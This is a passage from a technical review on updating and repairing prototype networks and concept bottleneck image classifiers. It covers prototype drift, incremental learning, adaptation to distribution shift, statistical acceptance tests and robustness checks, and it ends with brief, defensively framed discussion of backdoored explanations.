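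| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 77.96 | 63.74 | 83.37 | 96.07 |
| Tuned without the patch-prototype loss | 90.78 | 55.61 | 77.67 | 80.41 |
| Tuned with the patch-prototype loss | 91.02 | 66.40 | 82.97 | 96.74 |

Both tuned versions gained about 13 points of accuracy. Without the patch-prototype loss, all three explanation scores fell, with distinctiveness dropping by almost 16 points. Adding the loss fully or nearly restored them and raised accuracy by only 0.24 points. That gain is too small to mean much, since the paper's main results table lists the same full model's accuracy as 90.82% instead of 91.02%.

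In a more extreme case, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on the same DINOv2 network, with three added blocks and five prototypes per species. It reached 88.16% accuracy, but only 1.30% of its prototypes were consistent, so adding blocks evidently isn't enough to keep prototypes consistent.

The table scores each version separately, so it doesn't show whether a given prototype still marks the same body part as before. Without a version in which the original weights change, the comparison also can't show how much freezing them contributes. Zhu and colleagues report the computation required only as passes through the training data, one to find the prototypes and five for the tuning.

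They use the method to build a new model, but an owner could apply the same idea to repair an existing one. After replacing the bad prototypes, the owner would freeze all the prototypes and train an added block with both losses. R3's realignment, by contrast, has no loss term that ties a patch to a particular prototype of its class.

### Learning new classes without shifting the old prototypes

Drift is harder to prevent when the old training images are gone. Rymarczyk and colleagues studied a ProtoPNet that learns bird species one group at a time and isn't allowed to store photographs from earlier groups, so it can't project the old prototypes again.

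Their method, ICICLE, allows the feature extractor and the prototypes to move, but penalises changes in how the old prototypes respond. Before the network learns a new group, the software saves a copy of it. For each new photograph and each old prototype, the copy identifies the patches with the highest similarity. The penalty is

sum over those patches of |similarity in the saved copy − current similarity|

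The ordinary classification loss requires species labels for the new photographs, but the penalty does not. The penalty works because some part of a new bird will usually resemble an old wing prototype.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the features or in the distances to the prototypes. Penalising changes in similarity gave the best accuracy, probably because it constrains the network less. In ProtoPNet's formula, increasing a patch's squared distance to a prototype from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the similarity by 0.68, while increasing it from 1 to 1.01 lowers the similarity by only 0.005. The network can therefore change a patch's features with little penalty if no old prototype matches the patch closely.

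In most of their experiments, the penalty covers just one of the 49 patches in each photograph, so changes in the other 48 don't affect it. If the wing in the earlier example kept its similarity of 3.52 but the branch's rose to 4, the penalty would be zero, even though the heat map would now mark the branch. Rymarczyk and colleagues chose the single patch because it gave the best accuracy. They don't report whether covering more patches would have kept the heat maps more stable.

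Two further steps improve accuracy. New prototypes start from patches of the new photographs that resemble existing prototypes, since the wings of two species often differ only in detail. Starting from patches unlike any existing prototype tended to produce prototypes that showed background. After training on the last group, the software adds a constant to the class scores of each earlier group, because similarities to old prototypes fall during training. The classifier weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others.

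The table shows results for 200 bird species in four groups. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier groups. The overlap compares the regions that old prototypes highlight before and after later training. The last two columns give average accuracy over all groups, first when the network is given each photograph's group and then when it has to choose among all 200 species.

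| Method | Overlap | First group (%) | Last group (%) | All groups, group known (%) | All groups, group unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.151 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.334 | 24.4 | 60.2 | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 52.3 | 72.3 | 65.4 | 35.0 |
| Frozen feature extractor | 1 (by design) | 80.6 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 30.9 |

(The accuracies for the first and last groups also assume that the network knows the group.)

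ICICLE kept far more of the old explanations than the other methods that let the features change. Freezing the extractor preserves the explanations perfectly and maintains accuracy on the first group of species, but the network learns new species poorly. Freezing may be the better choice for an owner who only wants to add a few classes and cares most about the existing explanations.

Stable heat maps did not guarantee stable predictions. In one run, ICICLE's accuracy on the first group fell from 80.6% to 51.4% as the network learned the other three, although the average heat-map overlap for that group's prototypes was about 0.7. A prototype can keep matching the same wing while its similarity falls, or while prototypes of other species begin to match that wing too. Testing an update therefore requires measuring both accuracy and heat-map overlap.

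All the accuracies are low for this dataset. Even joint training on all four groups reached only 49.9% when the network had to choose among all species, far below the accuracy Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet. With 20 groups instead of four, ICICLE's accuracy on that task fell to 9.9%.

The ban on storing photographs explains much of the difficulty. Rymarczyk and colleagues compared ICICLE with GDumb, a simple method that stores a few images per class and trains a network from scratch on them. With ten photographs per species, GDumb reached 48.8% to ICICLE's 35.0% when the group was unknown, but 57.6% to ICICLE's 65.4% when it was known. (The paper's text mistakenly says GDumb won when the group was known.) An owner who is allowed to keep even ten photographs per class should therefore keep them.

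ICICLE's training takes up to 26 epochs for each group when there are four groups, and about 15 when there are 20. Each step also runs the saved copy on the new photographs, which ordinary training does not do. The paper gives no running times.

### Training a network to respond to corrected concepts

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid drift by freezing the feature extractor and training the layers after it. They start with an ordinary black-box classifier. They aim to let users improve its predictions by correcting concepts, as a doctor might with an x-ray classifier, even though the original model has no concepts.

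The method needs a fairly small set of images with both class and concept labels. The researchers first train a probe, usually a linear layer, to predict the concepts from the activations z at one layer of the network. When a user supplies corrected concept values, the software looks for new activations z′ that minimise

λ · (error of the probe's concepts at z′) + (distance between z and z′)

The remaining layers then calculate the class from z′. Suppose the probe takes its value for "fracture" from a single activation, which is 0.2, and the user corrects the concept to 1. With squared errors for both terms and λ = 3, the best new activation is (3 × 1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.8. A larger λ would bring the activation closer to 1.

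Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in the prediction loss when a user corrects concepts:

intervenability = average of (loss before the correction − loss after it)

If a correction raises the probability of the right class from 0.4 to 0.7, cross-entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.36, so the image contributes 0.56 to the average. A negative average means corrections do more harm than good. For a concept bottleneck model, the same definition applies to replacing the predicted concepts directly.

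Fine-tuning trains the later layers to predict the class from the edited activations z′. The feature extractor and the probe stay fixed, so the concept predictions can't drift. Laguna and colleagues also describe a version that updates the feature extractor, but they left it for future work. In that version, the probe would have to adapt to each change in the features.

The same objective could repair the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model by training the predictor on concept values that a user has partly corrected. If the user corrected every concept, this would be Koh and colleagues' independent training, in which the label predictor learns from the true concepts.

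The most realistic test used 54,276 chest x-rays, each from a different patient, selected from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. The task was to decide whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the 13 concepts included fracture, pneumonia and edema. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The concept bottleneck model learned from concept labels for the full training set of about 43,000 images, while fine-tuning the black box used concept labels for only about 5,400.

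The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Nobody had corrected any concepts at this stage.

| Model | Class prediction | Concept prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | 0.801 | 0.707 |
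| Black box after fine-tuning | 0.808 | 0.744 |

The fine-tuned black box beat the concept bottleneck model at predicting the class by 0.043, with a standard deviation of 0.007 for each model. The additional labelled images could explain part of its advantage over the original black box, but not all of it, because another network that learned concepts and classes together from the same images reached only 0.785.

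Supplying true concept values improved the fine-tuned black box more than the concept bottleneck model, but did not improve the original black box. In the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, it helped slightly, made no difference or did harm.

Corrections are unusually powerful in this task because most of the 13 concepts are themselves findings, so a user who supplies them all has nearly given the answer. The original black box did not benefit from corrections, which shows that its later layers relied little on the directions the probe had found.

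Fine-tuning did not make the concepts more accurate, since neither the features nor the probe changed. The concept bottleneck model still predicted concepts better as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (0.224 compared with 0.172), which is more sensitive to rare concepts. The fine-tuned network is also not a bottleneck, because its later layers still receive all the activations and can use information that none of the 13 concepts describes. Intervenability measures how useful corrections are, so a model can score well on it even if its uncorrected predictions are based on something other than the concepts.

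A low score doesn't always indicate a fault. Laguna and colleagues point out that a model should ignore concepts unrelated to the class, and that corrections can't help much if the model already represents the concepts almost perfectly.

The method needs little time or labelled data. Fine-tuning took between 10 minutes and an hour, while training a black box or concept bottleneck model on the x-rays took up to 10 hours. On artificial data, corrections still worked well after fine-tuning on just 50 examples, or 0.5% of the validation set.

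### Adapting concepts to shifted images

Features can also shift when the images change, even if the weights stay the same. A new camera or a different hospital's microscope may shift the vectors of familiar objects, much like the rotation in the first example. If the new images are labeled, the owner can add them to the training data, for instance with influence functions. For unlabeled images, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) developed a method called CONDA in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*.

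CONDA adapts concept bottleneck models built on large pretrained networks such as CLIP. It keeps the feature extractor frozen and updates the concept directions and the classifier layer. The new images have no class labels, so CONDA processes them in batches and assigns each image a guessed label, called a pseudo-label. This label comes from the more confident of two classifiers that use the same features. One compares the image with a text such as "a photo of a landbird", and the other is a linear layer trained on the original data.

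For each batch, CONDA makes three changes:

1. It moves the concept directions so that the concept values of each class look as they did in the original data.
2. It trains the classifier layer to predict the pseudo-labels from the new concept values.
3. It trains a few extra concept directions, usually five, with their own classifier weights. A penalty discourages them from duplicating existing concepts.

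The owner must have stored the mean and covariance of the concept values for each class, but doesn't need the original training images. Suppose there is one concept, with a mean of 2 for land birds, a mean of −1 for water birds, and a variance of 1 for both. An image with the pseudo-label "landbird" has a value of 1. Its squared distance is 1 from the land-bird mean and 4 from the water-bird mean. The first step minimises the logarithm of the ratio of these distances, which is log(1/4) = −1.39. Moving the concept direction so that the value becomes 1.5 lowers the logarithm to log(0.25/6.25) = −3.22.

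When a class has fewer images than there are concepts, its covariance matrix can't be inverted, so the distance can't be calculated without some simplification. The usual bird data, for example, has 112 concepts and about 30 training photographs per species. An added penalty keeps the concept directions close to the original ones.

The table shows average accuracy per class for post-hoc concept bottleneck models. The third column gives the accuracy of the better of the two classifiers that supply pseudo-labels.

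| Data after the shift | Before CONDA (%) | After CONDA (%) | Better pseudo-labelling classifier (%) | CONDA with true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reversed backgrounds | 32.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 95.4 |
| MetaShift, new backgrounds | 84.5 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 89.7 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blur and noise | 82.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, blur and noise | 51.5 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 97.3 |

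CONDA improved accuracy in every row, but never to much above that of the better pseudo-labelling classifier. On Waterbirds, it gained almost 29 points but reached only 60.7%, in a task where guessing gives 50%. CONDA adapts to a batch and then predicts that same batch, so with the true labels used in the last column, it is tested on answers it has just trained on. That explains how the CIFAR-100 model could reach 97.3% on distorted images after only 66.0% on clean ones. The last column therefore does not show what better pseudo-labels would achieve on unseen images.

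Adaptation can lower accuracy when the concept model is already better than the classifiers that supply the pseudo-labels. The accuracy of another type of concept model fell from 95.0% to 92.5% on the tissue images and from 89.8% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. When Choi and colleagues added strong noise to MetaShift, the first two steps of CONDA lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. An owner should therefore label at least a small sample of the new images to check whether adaptation helps.

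Different steps also suit different kinds of shift. Moving the concept directions helped most with blur, noise and the new hospital, where the objects were the same but their features had shifted. For new backgrounds, training the classifier layer alone worked about as well as the whole method, while moving only the concept directions could do serious damage. On Waterbirds, this reduced accuracy on the worse class almost to zero when the penalty on their movement was weak.

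Most of the computing time goes into the pseudo-labels. On a server with A100 graphics cards, a batch of 32 Waterbirds images took 0.19 seconds. A batch of 512 CIFAR-100 images took 17 seconds, of which 16.2 were spent on pseudo-labels.

The explanations changed with the predictions. Before adaptation, land concepts counted as evidence for land birds in the Waterbirds model. Every water bird in the shifted images stood on land, and after adaptation land concepts counted towards "waterbird". The new explanation describes the adapted model correctly, and Choi and colleagues present the change as a success because the explanation reflects the new data. However, the model has only replaced one confound with its opposite, so water birds photographed on water would probably cause errors again.

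The extra concepts are more promising. The original model had no concepts for bird parts, and three of the five new directions matched the captions "feathers", "wings" and "beak". Software chose these names by comparing each direction's values across the test images with CLIP's scores for a list of captions, and it accepted a name only if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. A direction that detects a background that usually appears with feathers could also pass this test.

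Choi and colleagues report no score for whether the original concepts kept their meaning after their directions moved. The owner could get one by applying the same naming procedure to every original direction before and after the update, with the same images and captions, and could then inspect the directions whose best caption had changed.

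## Testing whether an update holds

An updated model can score higher than the old one for reasons unrelated to the repair. The test photographs may suit it by chance or contain the same confound as the training photographs, or the extra training may have helped by itself. Before deploying the new model, its owner needs an acceptance test that rules out these explanations.

### Choosing the measures and controls

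The owner should first write down what has to improve and by how much, and how far other measures may fall. For a prototype that matches the background, the target could be higher activation precision, with limits on how much consistency, overall accuracy and accuracy on the affected class may drop.

An update that changes nothing can appear to succeed if the owner chooses the measures after seeing the results. With 20 independent measures tested at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the best of several runs has a similar effect. If the accuracies of five runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best run will be about 0.3 points above the average by luck. The owner should therefore tune all settings on separate validation photographs and use the test photographs only once.

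The updated model needs three comparisons:

- The old model shows whether anything changed.
- The old model with its bad prototypes deleted and its classifier layer refitted shows whether the update achieves more than the cheapest repair.
- The old model with its prototypes unchanged, trained further for as many epochs as the update took, shows what extra training achieves alone.

Suppose the old model scores 78.0%, the refitted one 78.2%, the one with extra training 79.2% and the updated one 79.5%. Of the updated model's 1.5-point gain over the old one, 1.2 points come from extra training. Li and colleagues' results for R3 don't include the comparison with extra training.

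### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Test accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of photographs. For accuracy p on n photographs, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 78% accuracy on the 5,794 test photographs of CUB-200-2011, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 5,794), or 0.54 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 77% to 79%.

If one model scores 78% and another 79%, and the owner treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.76 points. The one-point gain is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 19% of the time.

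The original and updated models' accuracy scores are not independent, because both models classify the same photographs. Most photographs are easy or hard for both models, so they don't help determine which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the photographs that exactly one model classifies correctly. If the update corrects b classifications and makes c others wrong, the gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of photographs, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n.

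On a test set of 5,794 photographs, a gain of one point means that the model classifies a net 58 more correctly. Suppose the update corrects 203 predictions and spoils 145. The standard error is √348/5,794, or 0.32 points, so the gain is 3.1 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If the update instead corrects 609 and spoils 551, the gain is still one point, but its standard error is 0.59 points and the evidence is weak. Refitting the classifier layer will usually change fewer predictions than retraining the feature extractor, so a paired comparison can detect smaller effects after a refit.

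A paired comparison requires the predictions for each photograph, not just an average accuracy with a standard deviation. The owner has these predictions, but readers of a paper usually don't.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a repair to one species. A species has about 29 test photographs, so classifying all of them correctly could add at most 0.5 points to the total. The owner should check that species separately, although the evidence will be limited. If the update corrects the predictions for five of its photographs and makes none wrong, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With six corrected and none made wrong, this falls to about 3%.

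### Variation between training runs

Even a convincing paired comparison applies only to the two models in it. Another run of the same update with a different random seed could give a different result, because the seed determines the order of the training photographs and, in R3, which patches the software tries as new prototypes.

Over five runs, Li and colleagues report standard deviations for the six bird networks of 0.12 to 0.27 points before R3 and 0.18 to 0.36 points after it. When the prototypes had changed but the rest of the network had not yet adapted, the standard deviations were 1.2 to 2.7 points. The random choice of patches therefore matters a lot at first, but retraining removes most of the resulting variation between runs.

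For VGG-19 with ten prototypes per class, accuracy rose by 2.02 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15 points, so variation between runs can't explain the gain. DenseNet-161's accuracy fell by 0.27 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

Every run used the same test photographs, so these standard deviations do not include sampling error, and more runs would not reduce that error. Gains in five of the six networks are also not five independent confirmations, because a test set that happens to favour R3's prototypes would favour them in every network.

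An owner needs the paired comparison to tell whether one particular new model is better, and needs several seeds as well to choose an update method. In either case, a one-point gain can be credited to the repair only if the model with equal extra training gained less.

### Projecting and inspecting again

After an update that changes the features, the owner should project the prototypes again and measure accuracy before and after. A large drop means that the prototypes had moved away from real patches, so the accuracy before projection was measured on a model whose prototypes could not be shown exactly as pictures.

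The software can also check each prototype against its picture by passing the source photograph through the current feature extractor. With ProtoPNet's formula and ε = 0.0001, an exact match gives the maximum similarity of 9.21, and a squared distance of only 0.001 between the patch and the prototype lowers it to 6.81. Any value below the maximum shows that the picture is out of date.

Someone then has to look at the new pictures, since accuracy is a poor guide to them. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a trained bird classifier, replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned it. The classifier was a ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. Accuracy on birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one feature extractor and from 86.1% to 83.6% with another. Only the smallest network had a large drop, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

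So a model can classify birds well with prototypes that make no sense as explanations. Small patches can also look more convincing than they should. One of the car prototypes paired black wings with black car doors, and another paired orange birds with orange cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find the similarity they expect. Inspectors should therefore see the whole source photograph as well as the patch, and several matches for each prototype.

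### Testing on data without the confound

Some confounds can't be seen in any picture. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, created one with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces in the image. They strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A similar confound might arise in practice if photographs of different classes come from different sources.

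The table shows the test accuracy of ProtoPNets trained on these photographs. For comparison, the second column gives the accuracy of ProtoPNets trained and tested on ordinary photographs.

| Feature extractor | Ordinary training and test (%) | Confounded training, same compression in test (%) | Confounded training, ordinary test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 |
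| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 |

On test photographs with the same confound, the faulty networks looked better than the ordinary ones. On photographs without it, their accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

The heat maps in the explanations marked plausible parts of the bird but did not show that the similarity depended on compression. An owner who suspects such a fault can make a copy of each test photograph with the suspected feature removed or added, then compare the predictions and the prototypes' similarities for the two versions. If the feature is a natural background, the owner needs new photographs or must cut out the birds and paste them onto other backgrounds.

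Hoffmann and colleagues also trained networks on photographs after compressing each one with a probability of 50%, regardless of species. These networks scored between 76.3% and 77.7% on ordinary photographs and at most 1.7 points lower on the test set with compressed species. Similarities still changed erratically, but less so. This was a new training run, so it doesn't show whether a short update with random compression could repair a network that already relies on the confound.

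### Noise and changes outside the highlighted region

A robust explanation stays nearly the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers test this with random changes, such as noise, and with adversarial changes, which an algorithm calculates to mislead the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move a prototype's best match to an unrelated place, for example from a bird's head to its stomach. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. They succeeded on 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs for a ResNet-18 network and 93.0% for a ResNet-34 network.

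These rates overstate how easily any single prototype moves, because the researchers tried the five most active prototypes in each photograph and counted a success if any of them moved. If the five attempts were independent, a 65% success rate per prototype would produce the 99.5%. The result still shows that the heat map can change completely without a visible change in the image.

Adversarial training, which includes such altered images in the training data, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few owners would accept a loss of about 20 points, especially where deliberate manipulation is unlikely.

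A heat map can also mislead because it marks where a match occurs, not everything that influenced it. Each patch vector depends on a larger area of the photograph than the patch it represents. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by adversarially altering the photograph only outside the box that marks the strongest match. If the explanation were accurate, the match would stay the same.

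Three scores measure how far the box moves, how much the similarity falls, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one. The location score is 1 minus the overlap that Rymarczyk and colleagues use to measure drift. If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, they share a third of their combined area, so the score is 0.67. In one published example, the similarity fell by 75% although nothing inside the box had changed.

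Of the four types of network tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable by every measure except location. TesNet, which uses a different similarity function, was the least vulnerable. Removing TesNet's special loss terms made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function makes it robust. ProtoPNet's function is very steep near an exact match, where a tiny movement lowers its value from 9.21 to 6.81.

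This weakness matters for repairs because activation precision can't detect it. A repaired prototype may have its whole heat map on the bird and still depend on the water behind it. To counter this in training, Sacha and colleagues pass each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise differences between the two heat maps. An owner can use the same two passes as a simple test, without any training. Some difference is normal because masked photographs look unnatural, so the useful comparison is between the size of the difference before the update and its size afterwards.

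The remedy improved the scores of all four types of network, averaged over three seeds. It increased training time by about 40%.

For everyday image changes, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes a milder test. It combines 5% noise, light blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality with small changes in colour, brightness and contrast, then measures how the location, strength and rank of each match change. The combined changes resemble the effect of using a different camera, but the result doesn't identify which change caused a problem, so an owner who finds a large shift would have to repeat the test with one change at a time.

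Measuring accuracy can't replace these tests. *OPAL* (2026) introduces a new type of prototype network and reports that removing two of the network's mechanisms preserved accuracy on birds but markedly lowered consistency and stability under random noise.

### Testing concept predictors

A concept predictor needs a similar test, in which the owner makes small changes to the images and counts how many concepts switch between yes and no. With 112 bird concepts, a switching rate of 2% would put about two wrong concepts into each explanation.

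These errors may not show up in the class prediction. If the value for "black wing" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and its weight is 2, the class score falls by only 0.2, but the explanation now describes the wing as not black. The owner should report changes in concepts and classes separately, and check the corrected concept by itself.

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate than prototype networks. Their concepts have fixed names and labels, so nobody can swap them for pictures of something else, and a false concept may be easier to notice than a misplaced heat map. They do not test this argument experimentally. They also cite a 2023 study by Sinha and colleagues, who examined how altered images affect concept bottleneck models and proposed adversarial training as a defence.

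### Robustness before and after an update

Most of these experiments compare separately trained networks, so they don't show how an update affects robustness. Neither Li and colleagues nor Donnelly and colleagues report a test with noise, compression or adversarial changes before and after their updates.

The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues. The block they added made the prototypes clearly less stable under random noise unless an extra loss tied the patches to the prototypes. But this evidence covers only one kind of noise, and they were building a new model rather than repairing a faulty one.

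Robustness after the update is unknown for R3 and Proto-RSet because it has not been measured, but some of Proto-RSet's effects are predictable. Proto-RSet leaves the features and prototypes unchanged, so noise affects the heat map of each remaining prototype exactly as before. The class score may become more sensitive to noise, however, because it depends on fewer prototypes with larger weights. In the least auklet example, one weight rose from 5.0 to 9.0. If noise lowers that prototype's similarity by 0.5, the class score now falls by 4.5 instead of 2.5.

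R3 changes the prototypes, the features and the classifier weights, so it could either increase or decrease the model's robustness. An owner can check by running the same altered photographs through the old and new models, which requires no training.

### Mistaken feedback

An update can pass all these tests even if the instruction behind it was bad. If a user rejects a valid head prototype, the model loses good evidence, and the effect depends on the remaining prototypes.

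In a large network, accuracy may not drop when someone removes a good prototype by mistake. Donnelly and colleagues in effect tested meaningless feedback by removing up to 100 random prototypes, and Proto-RSet maintained accuracy throughout. The owner would have to notice by inspection that the head prototype was missing. A small model is more likely to lose accuracy, as the skin-lesion classifier did when the researchers forced a removal that Proto-RSet had blocked. But Proto-RSet will not block the removal of a good prototype that others can replace.

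A mistaken rejection lasts longer in ProtoPDebug, because the rejected patch stays in the forbidden set and repels prototypes in every later round. The owner should keep a record of rejections so that someone can reverse any that were wrong.

R3 depends on the quality of its reward model, and with only 100 ratings the updated ensemble was less accurate than before the update. These ratings were honest but too few, so the experiment shows the effect of an unreliable reward model rather than of false ratings.

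Li and colleagues average six ratings per pair, which reduces the influence of one careless rater but does not remove it. If five people rate a pair 4 and one rates it 1, the average falls to 3.5, while the median would remain 4. Li and colleagues don't compare different ways of combining ratings.

Because Donnelly and colleagues had added the confounds themselves, they could screen out careless participants. A model's owner could do something similar by mixing in a few prototypes with known answers. The study does not report how the 20 rejected submissions would have affected the model, so the benefit of screening is unmeasured.

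Requiring agreement protects better against removing good prototypes than against missing confounds. Under Bontempelli and colleagues' rule, eight of ten people had to call a patch background. Three dishonest participants could therefore block the removal of a confound, but it would take eight to get a good prototype removed.

### Hostile updates

Someone who can train the model has far more power than someone who can only rate prototypes. Besides the car experiment, Baniecki and Biecek tested backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model give a wrong answer when an image contains a particular mark. They trained PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone x-rays so that the explanations concealed the mark's influence.

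In one skin-lesion model, ordinary accuracy went from 87.6% to 87.5%, but adding the mark changed the prediction for 91.0% of images. Across all six combinations of dataset and feature extractor, this version of the attack succeeded on 75% to 91% of images. Inspecting the prototypes did not immediately reveal the backdoor, because none of the photos used to illustrate them contained the mark.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest that ProtoPDebug might work as a defence, since it brings human judgment into training, but they did not test this idea. People would still have to see an image with the mark before they could reject it.

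If an update should change only the classifier layer, its owner can check it by comparing the new model with a saved copy of the old one. Every prototype and every weight in the feature extractor must be identical. Software can do this in seconds, and any difference shows that the update changed more than the owner approved. The comparison can't detect tampering within the classifier layer, and it is useless after a method such as R3, which changes the whole network.
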